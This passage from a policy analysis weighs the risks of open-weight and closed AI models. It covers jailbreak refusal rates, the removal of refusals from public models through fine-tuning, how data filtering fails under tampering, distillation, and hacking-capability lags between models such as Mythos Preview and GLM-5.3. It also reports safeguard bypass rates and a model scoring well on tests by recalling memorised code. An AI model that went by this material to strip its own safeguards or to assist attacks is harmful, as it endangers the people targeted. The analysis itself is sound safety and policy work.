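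OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model still did not refuse about one in twelve requests, and a real attacker can keep trying. OpenAI has also worked on safeguards that take earlier conversations into account, and it is stricter with accounts that seem risky.

Six or seven hours is only a day's work for an intelligence service or a gang hoping for a $500,000 ransom, but it may well be enough to make somebody acting on impulse give up. The institute also expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. The figures could overstate the protection, because once someone posts a jailbreak online, others can use it until the developer fixes it. They could also understate it, because testers who work with a company presumably don't lose their accounts for trying, whereas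 a criminal might lose theirs after the first hour.

### Why counts of incidents mislead

Almost all the cases above involve closed models, and most of them involve Claude. As with GPT-2 and GPT-3, this does not make closed models the more dangerous kind, or Claude more dangerous than its rivals. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on three things:

reported incidents = actual misuse × share somebody notices × share somebody publishes

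Suppose that people misuse a closed model 1,000 times in a year. Its developer notices 40% of the cases and publishes 5% of those, so the public hears of 20. People misuse an open-weight model 3,000 times in the same year. Outsiders notice 1% of the cases and publish half of those, so the public hears of 15. In this invented example, the closed model has a third of the misuse but more published incidents. If its developer then noticed twice as large a share of cases, the published count would rise to 40 without any increase in misuse.

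People discover misuse of a downloaded model mainly through its results. Investigators may be able to recognise an AI-generated picture, but they can seldom tell whether a model helped write malicious software, or which one. Even developers of closed models can see only how their own models are used. Anthropic acknowledged that it could observe only the use of Claude in the espionage campaign, though it thought that other leading models probably attracted similar misuse.

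Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This may reflect a real change, but Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify from a larger number of banned ones, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also write that the number of such attackers is growing, which a sample chosen in this way cannot establish.

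Their data suggest that the famous cases are unusual. About 69% of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software, but only 54 accounts used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, as the spies of 2025 had done. Anthropic likewise describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse.

Developers also choose what to publish. Publishing a threat report advertises a company's vigilance and supports the case for keeping models closed, which benefits a company that sells access to them. But it also reveals to customers and regulators that criminals got through, which is a reason to publish less. It is hard to know which motive is stronger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that systematic data on AI-assisted crime remain limited, and that the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own analyses.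 Threat reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but they don't reliably show how often.

### Stolen weights and copied models

All six layers depend on the model staying where the developer put it. If thieves copy the weights, the model is open to them and to anyone they share it with, though the public may still believe it is closed. The theft of a customer's access key is much less serious, because the developer can cancel the key.

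The known cases from 2026 mostly involve stolen access. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It obtained customers' keys from at least one company but never reached the model. Companies have a mixed record of protecting the weights themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of AI companies' voluntary promises in which the companies showed less commitment to securing model weights than to any other area. In August 2026 OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models, along with isolated environments for testing them. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard.

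Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of covertly distilling Claude through networks of fake accounts and stolen keys.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
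|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The accused companies compete with Anthropic, so it has an interest in presenting their success as theft. The table also doesn't show how much the copying improved their models, since these companies have capable researchers and do a lot of their own training. But OpenAI has also drawn attention to the practice since early 2025, and Google published a report on it in 2026.

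Bans have worked no better against companies that train on Claude's answers than against other misuse. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic has also tried making the answers less useful for training, for example by showing a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, but some of the companies found ways to recover the full text.

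When a closed model is distilled, meaning that another model is trained on its answers, the filters and monitoring stay on the original developer's machines. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could help a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have published open-weight models, so abilities copied from a closed model can end up in one that anyone can download.

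## What protection remains once weights are public?

Five of the six layers that protect a closed model work only when its developer runs it, so they don't protect copies that other people run. Developers can publish a filter along with the weights. Users can switch it off, but Tse and colleagues still think publishing one is worthwhile because it prevents accidents and deters unsophisticated users.

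Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI models to illustrate that a developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the closed model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. It could not have done the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

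That leaves trained refusals, which are part of the weights and so travel with them.

### How refusals come off

Refusal training comes after a model has learned most of what it knows, and it changes the model's responses much more than its knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. A modest amount of further training can remove this wrapper without teaching the model anything new. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a downloaded model to its own paperwork may accidentally make it less safe.

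*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) puts the cost of removing a model's safeguards at less than $200. Most users don't pay this, because one skilled person can alter a model and publish the result for everyone else.

Many people remove the safeguards from models whose weights are public. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face with deliberately removed safeguards, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Removing safeguards required some understanding of a model's internals until November 2025, when somebody released a tool that automated the work. The number of new altered models then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

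An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The tenth most popular had over 2.5 million, so a typical one probably had far fewer than the average. The two counts use different methods and are hard to reconcile, but either way there are thousands of these models.

It is less clear how much harm the altered models do. People also want models without refusals for fiction, sexual role-play and security work, or because needless refusals annoy them. 10a Labs found 1,643 publicly shared applications that use altered models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for things like hacking or fraud. The rest could serve harmful or harmless purposes. A language model classified the applications, and nobody checked its accuracy. The altered models also tend to be small. Those with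 between 3 and 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the total and are far weaker than the best models of 2026. The counts are good evidence that people remove refusals once weights are public, but weak evidence of how many people now have a dangerous capability.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still hold the knowledge needed to answer them, so a developer could try never to teach it that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without material related to biological weapons.

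The researchers made a list of telltale terms, such as "pathogen", and flagged documents containing at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. A milder filter used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in that final set and removed only about 5% of the set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

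The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. After the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one. In a harder format, where a model could not compare the options, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

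To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models still knew less about it than the unfiltered one. This was a big improvement over safeguards added after training, which had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The protection from filtering was less impressive in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and somebody who can run 100 training steps can probably run many thousands. They suspect that finding good training material would be harder. The documents and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. If so, filtering protects best against people who have computers but no access to experts.

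The researchers found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge, including school and college biology. But they left virology and medical genetics out of the biology check because those subjects overlapped too much with the material they had filtered out. The filtered models may well be worse at virology. They were also too weak to compete with other open models of their size, so the experiment could not show how much ability a leading model would lose through filtering.

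A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies it with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal handling of a subject, helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model. That is reasonable for a single abstract, but less reassuring when a model can search hundreds of papers by itself and explain how they fit together.

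It is also unclear which capabilities a developer can filter out. Filtering seems to suit precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. It works badly for general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Casper and colleagues treat hacking as an open question, since attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. A model that has never learned how programs fail will not be much use for repairing them. So filtering, the best-supported protection for open weights, may do little about hacking, the clearest current example of a dual-use capability.

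### Does filtering last?

Some later results on filtering training data are encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models, which matters because the models that cause concern are far larger than any in these experiments.

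*DETER* (November 2026) reports less encouraging results. It compared filtering with suppression, which trains a model to do worse on one subject while it learns everything else. At the largest size tested, about a billion parameters, the filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after retraining on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel. The suppressed model needed about 2 million tokens, 20 times as many, but still only 0.01% of the text in its original training. These figures measure how well a model predicts medical text, not how well it answers exam questions, so they can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. They do suggest that filtering doesn't always withstand that much retraining.

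*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) directly challenged *Deep Ignorance*. The same model can be written as different sets of weights that give identical answers, much as 1/2 and 2/4 are equal, but some of these versions learn faster than others. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* in this way, which took almost no computation, and then gave them a short course of hostile training.

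| Model after the same short training | Score on training questions | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The rewritten filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on the questions used in training. The researchers could also rewrite the unfiltered model to make it look as resistant to tampering as the filtered one, without removing any knowledge. They conclude that filtering may offer little or no resistance to tampering once the effects of rewriting are taken into account.

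That goes further than their data. On new questions the rewritten model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, although with only three runs of each the gap may be chance. The training was also much shorter than the original 10,000 steps. But the study undermines the main argument for filtering, that slow recovery proves the knowledge is missing. For now, a developer should assume that filtering makes an attacker's work harder by an unknown amount.

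### Training a model to resist

Another approach is to accept that the model has the knowledge and train it so that later tampering fails. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods. Some simulate attacks during training, and others, known as unlearning, are meant to remove knowledge of a subject after the model has learned it.

Safeguards built into models have a poor record once the weights are public. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its capabilities poses little threat. Tampering could raise every model's score above 0.74 on a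 harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

One defence reduced the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's general ability score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone had attacked the model. Few people would choose such a model when they could download a more capable one.

Some of the defences worked well, after careful adjustment, against a much weaker attack that used only a little harmful training data. In the best case, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The defences may therefore be useful to a company that has no wish to remove the model's refusals. Most of the models were small, though early tests on two larger ones gave similar results.

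Developers often test their own defences too gently. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers commonly report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, but that the best defences of the same kinds last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

### Hardware, skill and hosting companies

If the model itself does little to prevent misuse, the remaining limits come from what people need to use it. The largest open-weight models take expensive hardware and technical skill to run, so Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the most capable ones is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups. This limit weakens as developers make smaller models more capable.

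People can rent the hardware to run a model instead of buying it, but hosting companies can refuse customers. Websites that distribute models can remove altered ones, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual users. So far these sites have used this power sparingly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the altered models, with a warning that they were not for all audiences.

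Removing one model does little once others have copied it. But 10a Labs traced 52% of the compressed copies to only three accounts. One of these accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after the study's data collection, though further copies of its models remained elsewhere. The growth in applications also followed the arrival of an easy way to install altered models more closely than it followed the number of models available. Platforms could therefore probably reduce casual use by making these models harder to find and install. But they can't rely on every company to help, since one commercial service paid for its own altered model and sells access to customers, who don't need the hardware or skill to run one themselves.

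How much protection these measures give depends on the attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises developers for often being vague about who the attacker is, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The comparison below follows this approach, but it is rough and partly guesswork.

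| Obstacle | Novices | Criminal groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Download a model someone else has altered | Download one or alter it themselves | Alter it themselves |
| Cost of running the largest models | Need to rent or use a hosting service | Can rent | Can buy the hardware |
| A host or website that refuses service | Often enough to stop them | A delay while they find another | Hardly matters |
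| Knowledge filtered from the model | Hard to replace | Depends on finding an expert | Already have experts and data |

Each group also gains something different from open weights. A state that could already get past a closed model's safeguards gains secrecy. A criminal group gains continuity, since nobody can ban its account halfway through an extortion scheme. Novices gain the most new help, because closed models' safeguards are most effective against them. Novices are also the people still hindered by hardware costs, missing knowledge and uncooperative websites, so the protections that survive publication mainly limit them.

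### Inspection by outsiders

Defenders of open release argue that, on balance, it makes AI safer. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, look for flaws it missed and study how a model works inside, which often requires the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its time. Under closed release, those researchers would have needed the developer's permission.

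The dispute over filtering illustrates how public weights let outsiders check a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, and 14 months later an independent group used them to find a serious problem with the main result. If a company had announced the same safeguard for a closed model, outsiders would have had to take its word. But Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

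Supporters often compare open models with open-source software, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he likened Meta's Llama models to Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. Many people can inspect open-source code, and anyone who finds a flaw can trace it to particular lines and propose a correction. The project's maintainers check the correction and publish a new version, which users then install.

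Nobel and colleagues argue that the comparison with open-source software fails when a model needs repair, because a model's behaviour doesn't come from lines of code that anyone can read. Outsiders might notice that a model overuses the word "delve" and guess that its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but without the data they can't check the guess or correct the cause. They can fine-tune their own copy, but a deeper repair usually has to come from the original developer, much as it would with a closed model.

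Even a perfect repair would not remove the flawed copies people already have. This is partly true of software as well, since many people are slow to install updates, but they have a reason to install them because the flaws expose them to attack. A model's willingness to help with a crime endangers somebody else, and a person who wants that help has good reason to keep the old copy. The comparison with software therefore works fairly well for flaws that hurt a model's own users, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, but not for misuse.

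Developers can get some of the benefits of inspection before they publish a model's weights. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings and, according to Tse and colleagues, published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If inspectors find a flaw before release, the developer can still fix it for everyone. But the developer picks the inspectors, and may leave out the people who would have found the worst problem.

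## How much time does withholding a capability buy?

A developer that withholds a dangerous capability can delay its spread but can rarely keep it scarce for good, because competitors catch up and some publish their weights. An example from 2026 suggests a delay of four to five months. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, and at the end of August a Chinese company published the weights of a model with similar hacking abilities.

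### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview exploiting flaws than about it finding them. An exploit is code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Many flaws only crash a program, and it takes several more steps to get from a crash to control of the machine. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that Mythos Preview could take those steps and join them into a complete attack, and that this was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it.

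*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the model on 7 April. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing at the same time, giving selected defenders access to the model. They used it to search important software for flaws and found more than 10,000, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

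That figure is the number of flaws discovered. A flaw stays open to attack on each affected machine until someone writes a repair and the machine's owner installs it. The number of flaws that Glasswing had fixed on every affected machine by the end of August was presumably much smaller.

Anthropic soon had a rival at the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April, and Digital Today reported that it scored 71.4% on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest set of hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that many of the early tests were too easy to separate the two models. Harder tests of exploit-building did separate them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives Mythos Preview 57.2% on one such test, GPT-5.5 40.7%, and GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight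 model, 21.4%. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore kept a real advantage in building exploits out of general circulation, but a much smaller one in other hacking skills.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. In the meantime, Z.ai gave selected security partners access.

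Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, which was two months old. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the exploit-building score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests. Z.ai was trying to improve the model's ability to find flaws, and apparently did not aim for so large a gain in exploiting them. A closed developer could therefore badly overestimate its lead if it bases the estimate on how long rivals need to build a new model from scratch.

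The new model was also useful for defence. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) gives Z.ai's count of 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Axios reports that some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, although the Linux Foundation had been a Glasswing partner since April. Z.ai's findings may partly duplicate Glasswing's, but they suggest that many flaws remained after four months of searching.

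From Anthropic's announcement to the publication of Z.ai's weights took about 20 weeks. Z.ai's own delay accounted for two of them.

### How close did GLM-5.3 come?

Most of the comparisons use ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. In another test, ExploitGym, the model receives an input that triggers a flaw and tries to turn it into a working exploit.

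Anthropic's figures below, and CAISI's for GLM-5.3, come from *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a technology blogger's account of the two evaluations. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Z.ai's own figures.

| Tester | What the score counts | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Anthropic | Full takeovers of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
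| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |

The scores look inconsistent mainly because the testers compared GLM-5.3 with different models, though both comparisons are fair. Anthropic's comparison with the model it had withheld in April shows whether the withheld capability had become public. The gap was six exploits in 410 attempts, which could easily be chance. CAISI used the best American models of September, which had advanced since April, so its comparison shows how far open-weight models still trailed.

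The change from earlier models was sharper on Anthropic's second test, where GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser. One researcher left it working for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

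Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival. Vonk notes that Fasano and colleagues end by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, a request that could be both sincere and convenient. But the result doesn't make Anthropic's products look good, since anyone can now download something close to the model it withheld. CAISI has nothing to sell, although it is an American agency comparing American models with a Chinese one. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but clearly weaker than the best US models.

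One result fits less well with near-parity. *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced that test, reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of 898 flaws, about 17%. CAISI measured 9.4% for GLM-5.3, around half that rate. The two evaluations may have used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to treat the two models as interchangeable.

The security firm Irregular tested something closer to a whole attack, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. A model had to choose a route into a simulated network, move between machines and recover from its mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports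 that the previous model, GLM-5.2, completed none, often getting through the early stages and then losing its way.

In a separate exercise, Irregular found a problem with tests of flaw-finding. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had memorised much of the original code, and this contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorised the original code can look for what has changed, but this does not help it find flaws that were already there. Closed models do this too, so the problem does not particularly favour GLM-5.3, but it makes these scores a poor guide to how many previously unknown flaws open or closed models would find.

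GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to offset any of these abilities. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, partly because some of them need more control over a model than Anthropic's customers get. Irregular used GLM-5.3 exactly as Z.ai had published it and met no refusals. Two weeks of strengthening the safeguards had produced little protection against hacking, and modified versions of the model were online within days.

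Running GLM-5.3 still requires data-centre hardware, but anyone who can afford to rent it can now use such a capability without Anthropic's approval.

### Estimates of the lag

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a broader estimate in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

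AISI matched each open-weight model to the earlier closed model it most resembled and counted the months between their releases. It tested the models on 70 narrow tasks, such as analysing a program or finding a weakness in a website, and gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

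AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. The main one has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

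The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably overestimated the lag slightly. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, where an advantage like Mythos Preview's would matter most. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

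By late August one of them largely had, at least in building exploits. Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.3 still differ, mostly because they use different tests. CAISI put it at about four months, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests and got six to seven. Irregular saw closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. The differences are large enough to matter to a defender planning repairs.

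Even on one test, the gap between open and closed models can look small or large depending on the measure. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It completed the 32-step network once in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had done so twice in ten about three months earlier, so Kimi K3 was close behind by that measure. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it took full control in none of the 41 cases, compared with an average of 20 for the best closed models.

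*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took the Kimi K3 results as a sign that alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. That was a fair reading in August, but by the end of September Anthropic had counted 50 complete exploits from GLM-5.3 on the same set of flaws.

Closed models have also kept improving. On ExploitBench, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 about 36 percentage points behind Mythos Preview in July. In the September figures that Vonk reports, GLM-5.3 was about 39 points behind the best US model. CAISI may have scored the two rounds differently, but GLM-5.3's large improvement does not seem to have narrowed the gap, because the best closed models improved about as much. The best US model also reached the top of the scale, so ExploitBench can't measure any further lead.

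The length of this lead in months is hard to judge because a lag can only be measured afterwards. When a closed model suddenly improves, the gap in ability widens at once, but nobody can know the gap in time until an open-weight model reaches the same level. An estimate of four months in September means that open-weight models had reached the level closed models were at in May, but they may take more or less than four months to reach the September level.

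### When a delay helps defenders

In AISI's view, the lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. Whether they can use that time depends on what they are defending. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends largely on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether a good defence exists. In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders more because the maintainers can usually fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research, since many of the weaknesses that AI could exploit, such as people's willingness to believe a convincing fake, have no patch.

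Models that find software flaws are closer to the favourable case than most AI, because the software they attack can be repaired. A researcher who finds one flaw can tell the maintainers and wait for a patch before publishing it. But a company that publishes the weights of a flaw-finding model gives others the means to find thousands of flaws, most of which have no patch yet.

For a delay to protect a machine, three jobs have to fit inside it:

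time to find the flaw + time to write the patch + time to install it < capability lag

Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders find a flaw one month after they get a new model, and the maintainers publish a patch two months later. Half of the unpatched machines then install it each month. If an equally capable open-weight model comes out three months after defenders got theirs, it arrives on the same day as the patch, and every machine is still exposed. If it comes out after five months, about the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, 25% of machines are exposed. After seven months, about 6% are.

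So the value of a delay doesn't grow evenly. In this example, the first three months protect no machines by themselves, and the next two protect three quarters of them. Speeding up repairs works as well as lengthening the delay. If the maintainers had published their patch a month sooner, a five-month delay would have left 12.5% of machines exposed, the same share as a six-month delay with the slower patch.

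The example leaves out that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much real-world harm comes from flaws that have been disclosed and patched but remain on machines without the patch. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (April 2026) expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase over the following months.

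ExploitBench measures almost exactly this skill, because it gives each model the patch along with the flawed program. GLM-5.3's results on it are therefore directly relevant to Glasswing. Each patch for one of the 10,000 flaws protects the machines that install it, but it also gives someone with GLM-5.3 a starting point for attacking the machines that haven't. This would matter little if organisations installed patches quickly. When they don't, a large effort to find flaws can leave the slowest organisations worse off than before, unless attackers would soon have found the same flaws themselves.

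A delay also works better if defenders and attackers tend to find the same flaws. If software contains so many flaws that two searches seldom overlap, defenders may repair 10,000 and still leave attackers plenty to exploit. Z.ai's 2,436 discoveries are a little worrying, but it is impossible to say how worrying without knowing how many of them Glasswing had already found.

Restricting a model may also lengthen the lag, because competitors can't distil a model they can't query. This effect could be important, but nobody has measured it.

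### Is restriction already pointless?

By June 2026, some security specialists thought the argument over Mythos Preview no longer mattered. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". His evidence includes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He carelessly edited his CV on the server he was attacking from, and he often gave the models only vague instructions. Across more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Uren thinks an open-weight model running on local hardware could now do the same work.

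In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries more about what criminals can do with a moderately capable model they run in private. Saxe argues that no single difficult task limits most of the criminal economy, so a model that helps with many ordinary tasks could transform it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. The security firm Aisle had claimed that its own system beat Mythos in several tests.

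These critics are probably right about ordinary hacking. Somebody who breaks in through a known weakness doesn't need the best model, and withholding Mythos Preview did not stop the man in Addis Ababa. The claim about Aisle is harder to interpret, because if other tools can find the same flaws, attackers gain less from a public Mythos but defenders also gain less from Glasswing.

The critics' case is weaker for the capabilities that set Mythos Preview apart. When Uren wrote, the best open-weight model could not complete any of Irregular's attack scenarios and scored far below Mythos Preview at building exploits. Two months later, GLM-5.3 had closed much of that gap. Restriction was going to fail eventually, as Uren predicted, but until late August Mythos Preview still had capabilities that open-weight models lacked. Defenders with access to it could find and repair flaws that attackers with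 open-weight models would have struggled to exploit.

Uren proposes that governments stop concentrating on guardrails and export bans and instead improve the security of public and private systems, which he admits will be "a heavy lift". That work takes time, so governments would still have a reason to want a delay. A delay of a few months is most useful to organisations that can repair their systems in that time. An organisation that takes a year to install a patch gains little from a five-month delay.

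## Do biology and sexual imagery pose the same choice as hacking?

The choice between open and closed release depends on the kind of misuse. Holding back a hacking model for a few months can be worthwhile because people can repair software in that time. Nobody can make the human body resistant to a biological weapon that quickly, and getting an image generator first doesn't help a woman stop a stranger from using it to make a fake nude image of her.

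| | Hacking | Biological weapons | Sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker need besides the model? | A computer and a target with an unrepaired flaw | A laboratory, materials, practical skill and time | A photograph of the victim |
| Do defenders gain from the same tool? | Yes, they can find and repair flaws first | Partly: it can speed up research on vaccines and treatments, which still need testing and manufacture | Hardly at all |
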